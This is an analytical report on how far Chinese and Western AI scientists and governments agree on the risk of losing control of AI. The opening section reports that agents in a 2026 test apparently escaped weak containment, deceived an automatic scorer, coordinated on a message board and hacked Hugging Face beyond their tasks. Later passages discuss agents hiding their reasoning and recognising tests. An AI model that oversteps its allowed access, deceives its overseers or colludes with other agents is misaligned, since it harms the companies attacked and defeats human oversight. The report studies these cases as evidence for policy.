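Several experts blamed the people who ran the test. Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, said the testers had relaxed the usual controls, underestimated what the model would do, and measured success by whether it reached an objective. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools objected that talk of a rogue AI takes pressure off the company, because switching off safeguards "is a human decision".

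Others stressed containment. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Stephen Casper of Harvard said the test appeared to be neither well isolated nor well monitored. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, said companies had run such tests for years, but the models had now become strong enough for a failed test to damage real systems.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, told the same magazine that the behaviour was clearly unintended, though he did not claim that the model had developed malicious goals. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes the intrusion as an apparent case of misalignment, but notes that some people accused OpenAI of spreading a scare story to advertise its technology. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander called the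 intrusion a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at a task in ways its creators did not intend.

These explanations are compatible. Weak containment explains how the agents got out, and impossible tasks explain why they looked for another way to succeed. Neither explains why they used the opportunity to attack another company. The experts disagree instead about how likely a safe system would be to do the same, as the two imaginary scientists did.

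Unsolved tasks were concentrated in the agents' messages, which supports those who think that probability is high. So does the fact that only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched joined the message board. But many of the rest may never have found the board, so we cannot tell how many would have declined to join.

Other findings support a lower probability. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their tasks, and by the afternoon of 11 July the great majority of agents active on the board were taking part. At least one agent refused. Readers' comments on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, quote its reasoning that this was "malicious activity" and that it should stay away. If one agent could refuse under the same conditions, the test alone did not force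 the others to take part.

Some agents also risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. This is the best evidence of unintended aims, because the assigned goal does not explain it well. A less alarming explanation is that some of these agents had already seen a flag, expected the scorer to disqualify them and so had little to lose. OpenAI suggests that its models learned to cooperate by training with an official teamwork tool, and carried the habit over to a setting where nobody had permitted it. On either account, the agents acted in ways their developers did not intend.

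Many of the quoted experts spoke before the August reports, when the accepted story was that the agents had stolen answers. The reports should have made the misalignment reading more plausible. But there is some reason to doubt the evidence, because OpenAI investigated itself and has an interest in presenting the event as an outlier. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, could not confirm the claims in its report and had to let it remove confidential information. They relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, mostly on a model that had taken part in the incident. Readers on LessWrong noted that this model sometimes described the agents' behaviour too kindly. A sceptical scientist in Beijing would find it hard to accept that such a report settles the matter.

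### Incident records

Evidence from more incidents would help scientists judge whether the Hugging Face case was an outlier. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* reports that Anthropic's models also escaped internal testing and hacked companies in 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious, ideally with independent researchers, to find out how training and deployment conditions produced the behaviour.

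A log would reduce the dispute over probabilities only if companies also recorded the uneventful runs. Seven hundred agents attacking Hugging Face would be 70 percent of those with the opportunity if there were a thousand, but only 1.4 percent if there were fifty thousand. Companies would also have to describe the instructions, safeguards and tasks so that scientists could compare similar runs. Developers may resist because these details reveal how they train their models, which is why OpenAI withheld some figures from the METR report.

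Chinese and Western experts drew some of the same practical lessons from the intrusion. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face incident* quotes Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under China's industry ministry, who wants security teams to monitor an agent's whole sequence of actions and treat every agent as a potential insider threat. Casper separately argued that such monitoring should be standard. Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, asked for strict limits on agents' access and for reports that separate confirmed facts from speculation. None of these measures requires a view on whether the agents were misaligned. By contrast, a commentary from a channel of China's state broadcaster, published four days after the two August reports, insisted on a scientific definition of AI safety that both sides could accept.

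Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the intrusion a major warning that might be the last one. She fears that a later group of agents could maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company and draw in newer, more capable models. She judges the incident to have been more than halfway to an AI takeover, which is an impression based partly on her expectation that capabilities will keep growing very fast. But her concern about concealment fits the evidence. The agents tried to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people, and OpenAI found that their written reasoning described the deception openly. Agents that also concealed their reasoning would leave investigators much less to find. If a shared incident log later showed no new incidents, scientists could not tell from the log alone whether developers had solved the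 problem or their systems had become better at hiding it.

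## How far Chinese and Western AI scientists agree

An incident log shared by China and the West would narrow the dispute over misalignment only if scientists on both sides interpreted it similarly. It is hard to measure how close their views already are. Ideally, an annual survey would ask random samples of AI researchers in China and the West the same questions about the danger, but most of the available evidence is less direct.

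| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statements | Some experts on both sides accept the same text | Signatories select themselves |
| Collected public remarks | People in both countries discuss an idea openly | Compilers look for remarks that express it |
| Surveys | How common an opinion is | Respondents may not be scientists, or may not be candid |
| Research output | What scientists spend their time on | People can study a danger without thinking it likely |
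| National risk frameworks | What a government lets its advisers publish | Officials shape the text as well as scientists |

### Five dialogues, from Ditchley Park to London

The longest series of joint statements comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a set of Track 2 meetings. The scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell teaches at Berkeley. Yao and Zhang are at Tsinghua University, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. The non-profit Safe AI Forum organises the meetings and, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, takes no money from corporate AI labs.

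| Meeting | How the signatories described the danger | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | A "serious risk" that future systems escape human control; a possible existential risk in the coming decades | Registration of powerful models, red lines that trigger a shutdown, a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes" | A ban on systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, deceive their makers or help people to build weapons of mass destruction |
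| Venice, September 2024 | Loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all humanity | Emergency plans, proof of safety before release, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Some present systems already undermine their makers' controls | Compulsory safety evaluations, red lines that others can verify, systems designed to be safe |
| London, April 2026 | Criminals and terrorists will soon have powerful tools for cyberattacks, and later for biological ones | Protection of infrastructure, tests before release, controls on access |

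In 2023 the signatories treated loss of control as a future risk. By the Shanghai meeting they said that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". This is a bold claim because propensity is hard to test, but the signatories supported it with examples and case studies. If both sides now accept the same demonstrations as evidence, they have moved closer to agreeing on tests of validity, the part of Haas's standard that AI experts are furthest from meeting.

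The London statement puts less emphasis on loss of control than the Shanghai statement did, but this probably reflects the agenda more than the founders' beliefs. The London text mentions loss of control only in its last paragraph, as one of several future risks for which the trouble in cyberspace should serve as a warning. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) shows that the London discussions focused on attacks that use AI, just as those in Shanghai focused on deception. All four founders signed both statements, nine months apart. The change in emphasis may also reflect a judgement that two rival governments can more easily unite against terrorists than against a danger their own companies might create.

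In IDAIS's Venice statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the signatories wrote that developers should prove their systems will not cross the Beijing red lines, but that to apply this rule "we need to build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines". They proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to crossing a line, but did not set any. Even scientists worried enough to attend had not yet settled where those thresholds should be.

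### One statement in two languages

The Chinese and English versions of the statements that scientists sign do not always match. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, Russell's research centre, prints the first statement in both languages. In the English version, AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", whereas the Chinese version states that it will.

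The English and Chinese versions of the London text differ on the stakes and on joint action. Tsinghua AIR, which Zhang founded, published both the English text and the official Chinese translation in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The English refers to trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, and the Chinese to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Both recommend that states commit to preventing the threats, but only the Chinese version includes preventing them together.

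These are probably slips of translation, and none of them changes what the signatories recommend. But the precondition claim requires scientists to agree on the size of a danger, and the two versions differ roughly tenfold on both money and lives. If the signatories had worked out these figures as estimates, somebody would probably have noticed the discrepancy, so the numbers seem to be there for emphasis.

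### The same names

Suppose each country has 1,000 senior AI scientists. Organisers could find fifteen in each country to sign a warning about loss of control whether 900 of the 1,000 feared it or only 30 did. A joint statement therefore proves that some scientists on both sides are worried, but gives almost no evidence of how many.

The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and on the Safe AI Forum's pages allow a rough count of Chinese signatories. Four people from Chinese institutions signed in 2023, and fifteen signed in Shanghai in 2025. Over the first four dialogues, about 25 people from Chinese institutions signed at least once. Eleven of them signed more than once and account for 30 of the 44 Chinese signatures.

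The same people appear in other texts. Yao and Zhang sit on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, as does Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who signed three of the IDAIS statements. Yao, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI, also signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which readers can sign by writing in. Such texts are only partly independent evidence because they involve some of the same few scientists.

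Recurring names are less of a problem for Haas's theory, which concerns small networks, and he told researchers to look for this pattern. The Chinese group also has the access to officials that he thought mattered. In Beijing the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). But officials can express enthusiasm without committing to anything, and the organisers had an interest in reporting it. The group has also drawn signatories from outside universities, including the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu, a head of research at ByteDance and, in Shanghai, two staff of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute.

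### What the Singapore Consensus settles

The Singapore Consensus draws on a wider group. Singapore, which is on good terms with both powers, invited scientists to agree on research priorities in April 2025 and again in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second edition, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. They took part as individuals, so the consensus does not bind their employers.

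The 2025 edition divided the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. In 2026 the contributors added a fourth area, society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also gave more attention to systems that resist oversight. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, behaviour that undermines control is now "a major challenge to safety testing in practice" and an early warning of loss of control. The priorities include tests that still work when a model can recognise them and hide its aims, and ways to check the oversight that developers now delegate to other AI systems.

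This document is the best evidence that Chinese and Western specialists understand the problem in similar terms. Its contributors had to specify what they wanted to find out, which is harder to fake than general concern. It also discusses how much a clean test record proves, the question that divides worried scientists from doubtful ones.

Scientists who differ widely on the odds of catastrophe can nevertheless agree on a research agenda, because they can all want better tests. The document therefore does not bring their estimates any closer. It recommends sharing safety research partly because doing so helps every country and gives away little competitive advantage. It describes itself as a scientific consensus on priorities, not a policy document, and it does not commit anyone to limits.

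The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, is even weaker evidence of agreement. China is among more than 30 countries and organisations that nominated members of its advisory panel. But according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the panel gave only technical feedback, which members can give without sharing the report's conclusions.

### Public remarks and private opinions

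*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects statements that leading scientists and officials in each country have made at home. It cites a paper by computer scientists at Peking University arguing that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself more intelligent, would by default end in catastrophe. Fang Binxing, who directs a network security laboratory in Guangzhou, wrote in 2020 that machines defending their "right to survive" could harm people. American witnesses gave Congress similar warnings.

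Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to describe the debate about how likely those risks are. Their study shows that Chinese experts discussed these ideas in their own language, not only at meetings arranged by foreigners, but it cannot show how common the ideas were. Wasil and Durgin attributed concern about existential risk to "some influential minority" of Chinese scholars. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) has the same limitation, because MIRI, an American research group that campaigns against building superintelligence, gathered remarks that show a Chinese wish to cooperate.

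The Chinese word *anquan* can also mislead researchers, because it means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies). In 2024 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published a document telling providers of generative AI to be careful with models that can deceive people or copy themselves. The same document listed content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system among the main *anquan* risks. A researcher who counted every Chinese text on AI *anquan* as a text about AI safety would mistake a good deal of censorship for concern about misalignment.

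Surveys avoid some of these problems because pollsters do not choose respondents for their opinions. Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, China's two leading universities, in April 2024.

| Question | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 7% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% |
| AI will be developed safely without US–Chinese cooperation | 26% | 61% |
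| The world should pause large AI systems for at least six months | 35% | 43% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 64% |

The students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Americans also ranked AI last in a poll by Rethink Priorities, although in a YouGov poll that Corvino and Li cite, 44 per cent of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause extinction. But when the students were asked which AI risk worried them most, more chose existential risk than any other except surveillance and loss of privacy.

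The survey covered students rather than scientists, and its results may be out of date after two years, given how quickly AI changes. Corvino and Li also warn that respondents may have given socially desirable answers, since they had to supply a WeChat account to be paid. This is a greater concern for the questions on regulation and cooperation, where the popular answer matched government policy, than for the question about extinction, on which Beijing had taken no strong public position. The survey is thus modest evidence that, even among well-informed young people in China, only a minority worried about loss of control.

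All public evidence from China may be less than candid, because scientists there need official permission for much of their foreign contact. A scientist who is more alarmed about AI than the government may keep quiet, while one who is not alarmed at all may sign a statement that suits the government's diplomacy.

Research output should be harder to distort than signatures, since writing a paper takes far longer than signing a statement. Pan Xudong of Fudan University and Yang Yaodong, who runs an alignment laboratory at Peking University, are IDAIS signatories who also do safety research. But any count of Chinese safety papers would have to exclude work on filtering banned content and be compared with Chinese AI research as a whole. Corvino and Li judged in 2024 that funding for dedicated safety research in China remained weak, and that the state had yet to invest heavily in it.

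### Three versions of an official framework

TC260 has published a version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates China's internet. Readers can compare the versions over time, which no other Chinese source allows.

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes the first two versions. In 2024 the drafters wrote that they could not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control. In 2025 they added that AI's intelligence might leap forward suddenly and unexpectedly, and adopted a principle of trustworthy use and "preventing loss of control". Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read the second version as a sign of growing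 concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in the thinking behind Chinese AI governance.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the principle and goes further. Its drafters write in the preface that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself through recursive self-improvement, and that people need to be vigilant about whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. It also has an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the drafters came from state research bodies, scientific institutes and companies.

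The wording resembles that of the scientists' statements. Six months before the first framework appeared, the Beijing signatories had proposed red lines against systems that copy themselves and seek power. But TC260's rules for generative AI mentioned deception and copying in the same year, so this is not a clear example of experts teaching their government. The committee may have learned from the scientists, or both may have taken the ideas from the same international literature. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that China's scholars debate AI governance intensely but that much of this debate seems to have little effect on policy.

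The framework and the Beijing signatories also differ on remedies. The signatories wanted nobody to build a system that improves itself without human approval or help. Version 3.0 of the framework says such improvement may have begun and calls for vigilance, and its opening principles make promoting AI innovation the first priority.

*New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), from ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and peace, summarises a study by the Strategic Foresight Group. The study found that China, the United States, the European Union, India and others were taking increasingly complementary approaches to four extreme risks, including loss of control. The group proposes a global compact on such risks, so it had a reason to find common ground. Countries can also adopt complementary rules while holding different beliefs, as they did in the Mediterranean.

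### The evidence against agreement

In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies called for slower AI development. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes editorials in Chinese state media that called the appeal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance (China Daily) and a "Cold War playbook" (Global Times). According to the article, Chinese policymakers generally see AI as a powerful technology that standards, regulation and state oversight can control, and have not made extinction a central worry.

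These are the opinions of editors and officials, so they are better evidence of adoption than of agreement among scientists. The Global Times even argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Tse told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. He is well placed to know, though his organisation exists partly to promote such dialogue. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), by three Americans who travelled to China that spring to discuss loss of control, similarly reports a basis for structured talks, though they too met people willing to discuss it.

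However, two groups can accept the same list of dangers but rank them differently, and so disagree about which ones justify a sacrifice. If Chinese experts rank loss of control well below cyberattacks or social instability, they will in effect be advising their government that dealing with it can wait.

### Which parts of the assessment the two sides share

The best-documented agreement is that the danger exists. Senior scientists from both countries have repeatedly said that advanced AI could escape human control, and the Chinese government's standards committee has published the same view three times, in increasingly strong terms. This agreement is documented for only a few dozen prominent people on each side. It is not known whether most Chinese AI researchers share the view, and the student survey gives some reason to doubt it.

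The two sides also agree on much about causes and modest precautions. The Singapore contributors agree that models may recognise tests and conceal their aims, and they want similar research in response. They and the IDAIS signatories favour testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards.

There is less agreement on stronger measures, but the London signatories' position on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, deserves more weight than a general warning. They called the release of the most advanced of these models irreversible and asked for delays where tests justify them. Chinese companies have made such releases a selling point, and in 2023 Beijing urged countries to share AI under open-source terms. The Chinese scientists who signed therefore accepted a recommendation that runs against their country's commercial interest, which makes it more likely that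 they meant it. There is no comparable sign of agreement on outside inspection. CNA notes that China, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

There is almost no evidence that Chinese and Western scientists agree on the size of the danger or its trigger point. The statements from Ditchley Park, Venice and London give no probability of losing control, and the only figures for the losses at stake differ between the two languages. The red lines do not mark a trigger point. On how the harm would cross borders, the Venice signatories simply assert that the risks are global. The London statement is more specific, but it covers criminals and terrorists using AI, not a system that escapes by itself.

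Chinese and Western scientists have not agreed on how large the danger from loss of control is, so the strong form of the precondition is not met. The weaker form is met among the experts who attend these meetings, since they agree that the danger is real.

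## What governments have jointly said about the AI threat

Agreement among Chinese and Western scientists can bring their governments to cooperate only if those governments adopt it. The most visible sign of adoption is a government's formal endorsement of a statement, which need not bind it to act. Between 2023 and 2026, governments issued joint texts at four AI summits, in Britain, South Korea, France and India. The table compares what the signatories wrote about the danger. For Seoul, it uses the ministers' statement because the leaders wrote little about specific dangers.

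| Text | The danger in general | Loss of control | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Unintended issues of control" | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | "Severe risks", including help with chemical and biological weapons | Systems that evade oversight, deceive people or copy themselves | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
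| Paris statement, February 2025 | Risks to "information integrity" | Nothing | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | "Potential security aspects" | Nothing | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The United States and China both endorsed the texts from Bletchley and New Delhi, but only the Bletchley text refers to loss of control.

### Catastrophe and control at Bletchley Park

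*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, and New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories wrote that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional". They also wrote that "substantial risks" might come from misuse or from problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". They attributed these risks partly to people not fully understanding what the models can do.

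This wording left each government considerable room for interpretation. A government that feared only terrorists armed with AI could sign, because the catastrophic harm might be deliberate and the control problems were only "substantial". The signatories accepted that a danger exists and said that many AI risks are "inherently international". They gave no probability, estimate of losses or trigger point.

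The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit promised little beyond building a shared scientific understanding of the risks, supporting a research network and meeting again in 2024. Each would develop its own policies, which might differ according to "national circumstances". The UK government, which hosted the summit, described the result in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) as a "shared consensus" on AI's opportunities and risks. The governments had agreed on the wording of their joint declaration, but it is harder to establish whether they agreed on the risks themselves.

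The next day, a smaller group went further and backed cooperation between governments and developers on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the supporters as ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. China was not among them, and the list does not show whether Beijing declined or the hosts left it out.

### The most specific text, without China

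The same ten countries and the European Union adopted the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union then issued their own statement. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both texts. The ministers wrote that severe risks could arise if a model were able or inclined "to evade human oversight", for instance by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also acknowledged the need to prevent "misuse or misalignment".

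They dropped the word "catastrophic" but described causes much more clearly than the governments at Bletchley had. Testers can look for deception or unauthorised copying, but "issues of control" is too vague to test for. The list also resembles the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists had proposed in Beijing two months earlier.

China took part in the Seoul summit but signed none of its texts. In their text, the leaders promised to promote "democratic values", which Beijing would have found awkward, but the ministers did not repeat that phrase in theirs. Whatever its reason, China did not endorse the ministers' text, which was the closest to what its own scientists had accepted.

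The ministers also planned to work with companies and academics on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Such thresholds would have begun to fill the largest gap in the scientists' assessment, which was the lack of a trigger point.

### How the danger disappeared from the texts

The French government wanted a summit about adopting AI and investing in it. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the British had limited their summit to 100 people from 30 countries, while the French invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. France also announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion. Meanwhile, experts discussed loss of control at side events.

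Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission support the Paris text (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories commended the two earlier summits for their work on safety and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity. They did not mention catastrophic harm, misalignment or the thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul.

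A year later the governments in New Delhi left out even the word "risk", along with "safety", and used "voluntary" ten times. In the version from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), they came closest to describing a danger when they said that a deeper understanding of AI's "potential security aspects" remained important. They also recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policies that enable innovation. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the text.

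By 21 February, 88 countries and organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and three more joined within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The ministry's list has 92 names, including Russia. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many participants had hoped the summit would help middle powers shape AI, so that its benefits did not go mainly to a few American and Chinese companies, and that some left with mixed feelings.

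The United States refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, took this as evidence that the New Delhi agenda was "AI-industry approved" (Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, 2026). She may be right about the industry's influence, but a government could also have signed because the declaration did not require it to do anything.

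The weaker language probably has several causes. The number of countries rose from 28 at Bletchley to 90 in New Delhi, and a larger group has to settle for words that nobody rejects. The hosts also chose different themes, and the American government changed between Seoul and Paris. Doubts among scientists are a poor explanation, because laboratory evidence of deception and resistance to shutdown grew over the same period. The New Delhi text predates the attack on Hugging Face by five months, so it is not evidence of how governments reacted to that.

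### Why Washington and London did not sign in Paris

The British government has explained several times why it refused to sign the declaration. On the day of the refusal, Downing Street said the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). Two weeks later Lord Vallance, a science minister, told Parliament in a written answer that the government agreed with much of the declaration, but that it lacked "practical clarity" about global governance and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions of national security (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

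Another minister, Twycross (2025), repeated both objections in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July. She added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Because the ministers' accounts are consistent, they are a reliable record of the official position, but they don't rule out that Britain also wanted to stay close to the United States.

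The American government did not immediately give a reason for not signing, according to a Reuters report carried by Teiss, *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*. CSIS cites reports that American officials disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateral action and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

The closest thing to an official reason is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to an Associated Press report in The Journal. *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*, an editorial on the US government's broadcasting site VOA, reports his warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry but does not mention the joint statement.

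The Paris statement did not address whether AI could escape human control, so we can't infer a government's view on that from its decision to sign, as China did, or to refuse, as the United States and Britain did. Britain wanted the statement to include more about security, and days after the summit it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

### A scientific report that governments do not approve

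Governments also set up scientific bodies. The Bletchley summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*. CSIS notes that the first edition had more than a hundred contributors and appeared a week before the Paris summit, but that the governments in Paris did not mention it in their statement.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that they had full discretion over the content of their report's second edition. The advisory panel, nominated mainly by governments, commented on a draft alongside senior researchers, companies and civil society groups, and the writers took up comments "where appropriate". A disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

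The report does not need governments' approval, as the climate panel's summaries do, so no government can veto a finding about loss of control. No government has accepted such a finding either, and Beijing could nominate a panel member and still treat every conclusion as the opinion of foreign academics.

The writers handle disagreement largely by setting out a range of possibilities. They consider it plausible that AI progress will slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically before 2030. They write that some risks are already causing documented harm, while others are more uncertain but could be severe. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

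This approach suits the range of views among the report's senior advisers. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread gradually. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, the Chinese founders of the IDAIS dialogues, are also advisers. Readers with opposite expectations can each find support in such a report, which makes it more acceptable but less useful for judging the value of restraint.

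The second edition is narrower than the first. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on the most capable systems, and it adds forecasts by outside researchers. Loss of control has its own section under malfunctions. Bengio and colleagues also report that models recognise tests more often than they did a year earlier.

Britain is the report's main sponsor, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The British and Indian ministers responsible for AI wrote forewords. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, drew attention to thresholds for dangerous capabilities and to "if-then" commitments, under which a developer promises to take specific precautions if a model reaches a specific ability. The declaration adopted at his government's summit that month included neither thresholds nor if-then commitments.

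The 2026 edition lists China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated panel members. In Seoul, American leaders had joined others in declaring that they would use the report to guide their policies "where appropriate". Many of the writers and advisers still work at American universities, so the report lacks American government backing but not American expertise.

### The United Nations panel

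In Paris, governments also reaffirmed the promise UN members made in the 2024 Global Digital Compact to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly set up the panel in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposes its 40 members and the Assembly appoints them. They serve in a personal capacity, and no country may have more than two. Each year they are to summarise research on AI's benefits and risks, without prescribing policy, for a meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

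Governments choose the panel's members, but not the writers of the *International AI Safety Report*. They don't negotiate the panel's findings sentence by sentence, the way they negotiate the climate summaries. A government that votes for the members accepts the process in advance, so it may find the result somewhat harder to dismiss.

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States argued that the UN was exceeding its role. The panel had not yet assessed anything, so the objection was to the institution and not to its science. The objection still matters for cooperation between rivals, because Chinese officials can cite the findings of a panel their government voted for, while American officials would be citing one their government opposed.

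### Signing, believing and acting

A government endorses a description of a danger when it formally accepts the wording. It believes the description when its officials rely on it in making decisions, and acts on it when it spends or gives up something as a result.

Whether China endorsed a joint statement has been a poor guide to what its officials said about the threat months later. China endorsed the Bletchley text, which refers to control, but six months later Chinese officials in Geneva dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic. China did not endorse the Seoul ministers' account of systems that evade oversight, but four months later its standards committee wrote that it could not rule out an AI that copies itself and seeks power. Different officials were involved, so neither case shows what China's leaders thought.

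American endorsement depended on who was in office. The Biden administration signed the Bletchley Declaration, and fifteen months later Vance mocked the summit's subject, AI safety. Young's argument that states negotiate rules for many years ahead requires more continuity than the United States has shown.

A government gives up very little by signing a summit declaration. It may sign to please the host, secure an invitation to the next meeting or avoid criticism for refusing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government that believes in the danger would sign 95 per cent of the time and one that does not would sign 80 per cent of the time. An observer who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that a government believed in the danger would raise that estimate only to 54 per cent after it signed. A refusal would lower the estimate to 20 per cent, but only if the observer had no other explanation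 for it, and the British case in Paris shows how misleading that inference could be.

A government's signature would be much better evidence that it believes in the threat if the text imposed a heavy obligation, such as opening its companies' laboratories to foreign inspectors, because doubters would rarely sign. None of the four summit texts comes close to requiring that.

### What followed the promises

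Signatures could still predict what governments did next, even if they reveal little about what those governments believed. This can be tested only if a promise is specific enough that a government could break it.

| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| Bletchley: meet again in 2024 and build a shared scientific understanding | The Seoul summit and two editions of the *International AI Safety Report* |
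| Seoul leaders: support safety institutes and connect them | Several institutes cooperated, though Britain and the United States later removed "safety" from the names of theirs |
| Seoul ministers: try to have proposals on thresholds before the Paris summit | No thresholds in the Paris statement |
| Paris: set up the UN scientific panel | The General Assembly created it six months later |

Governments mostly kept their promises to hold meetings, fund research and create institutions. The one plan that might have led to limits on companies did not appear in the next summit's text. None of the four texts included a promise to accept limits on a national AI programme, so they cannot show whether endorsement leads to the highest grade of cooperation.

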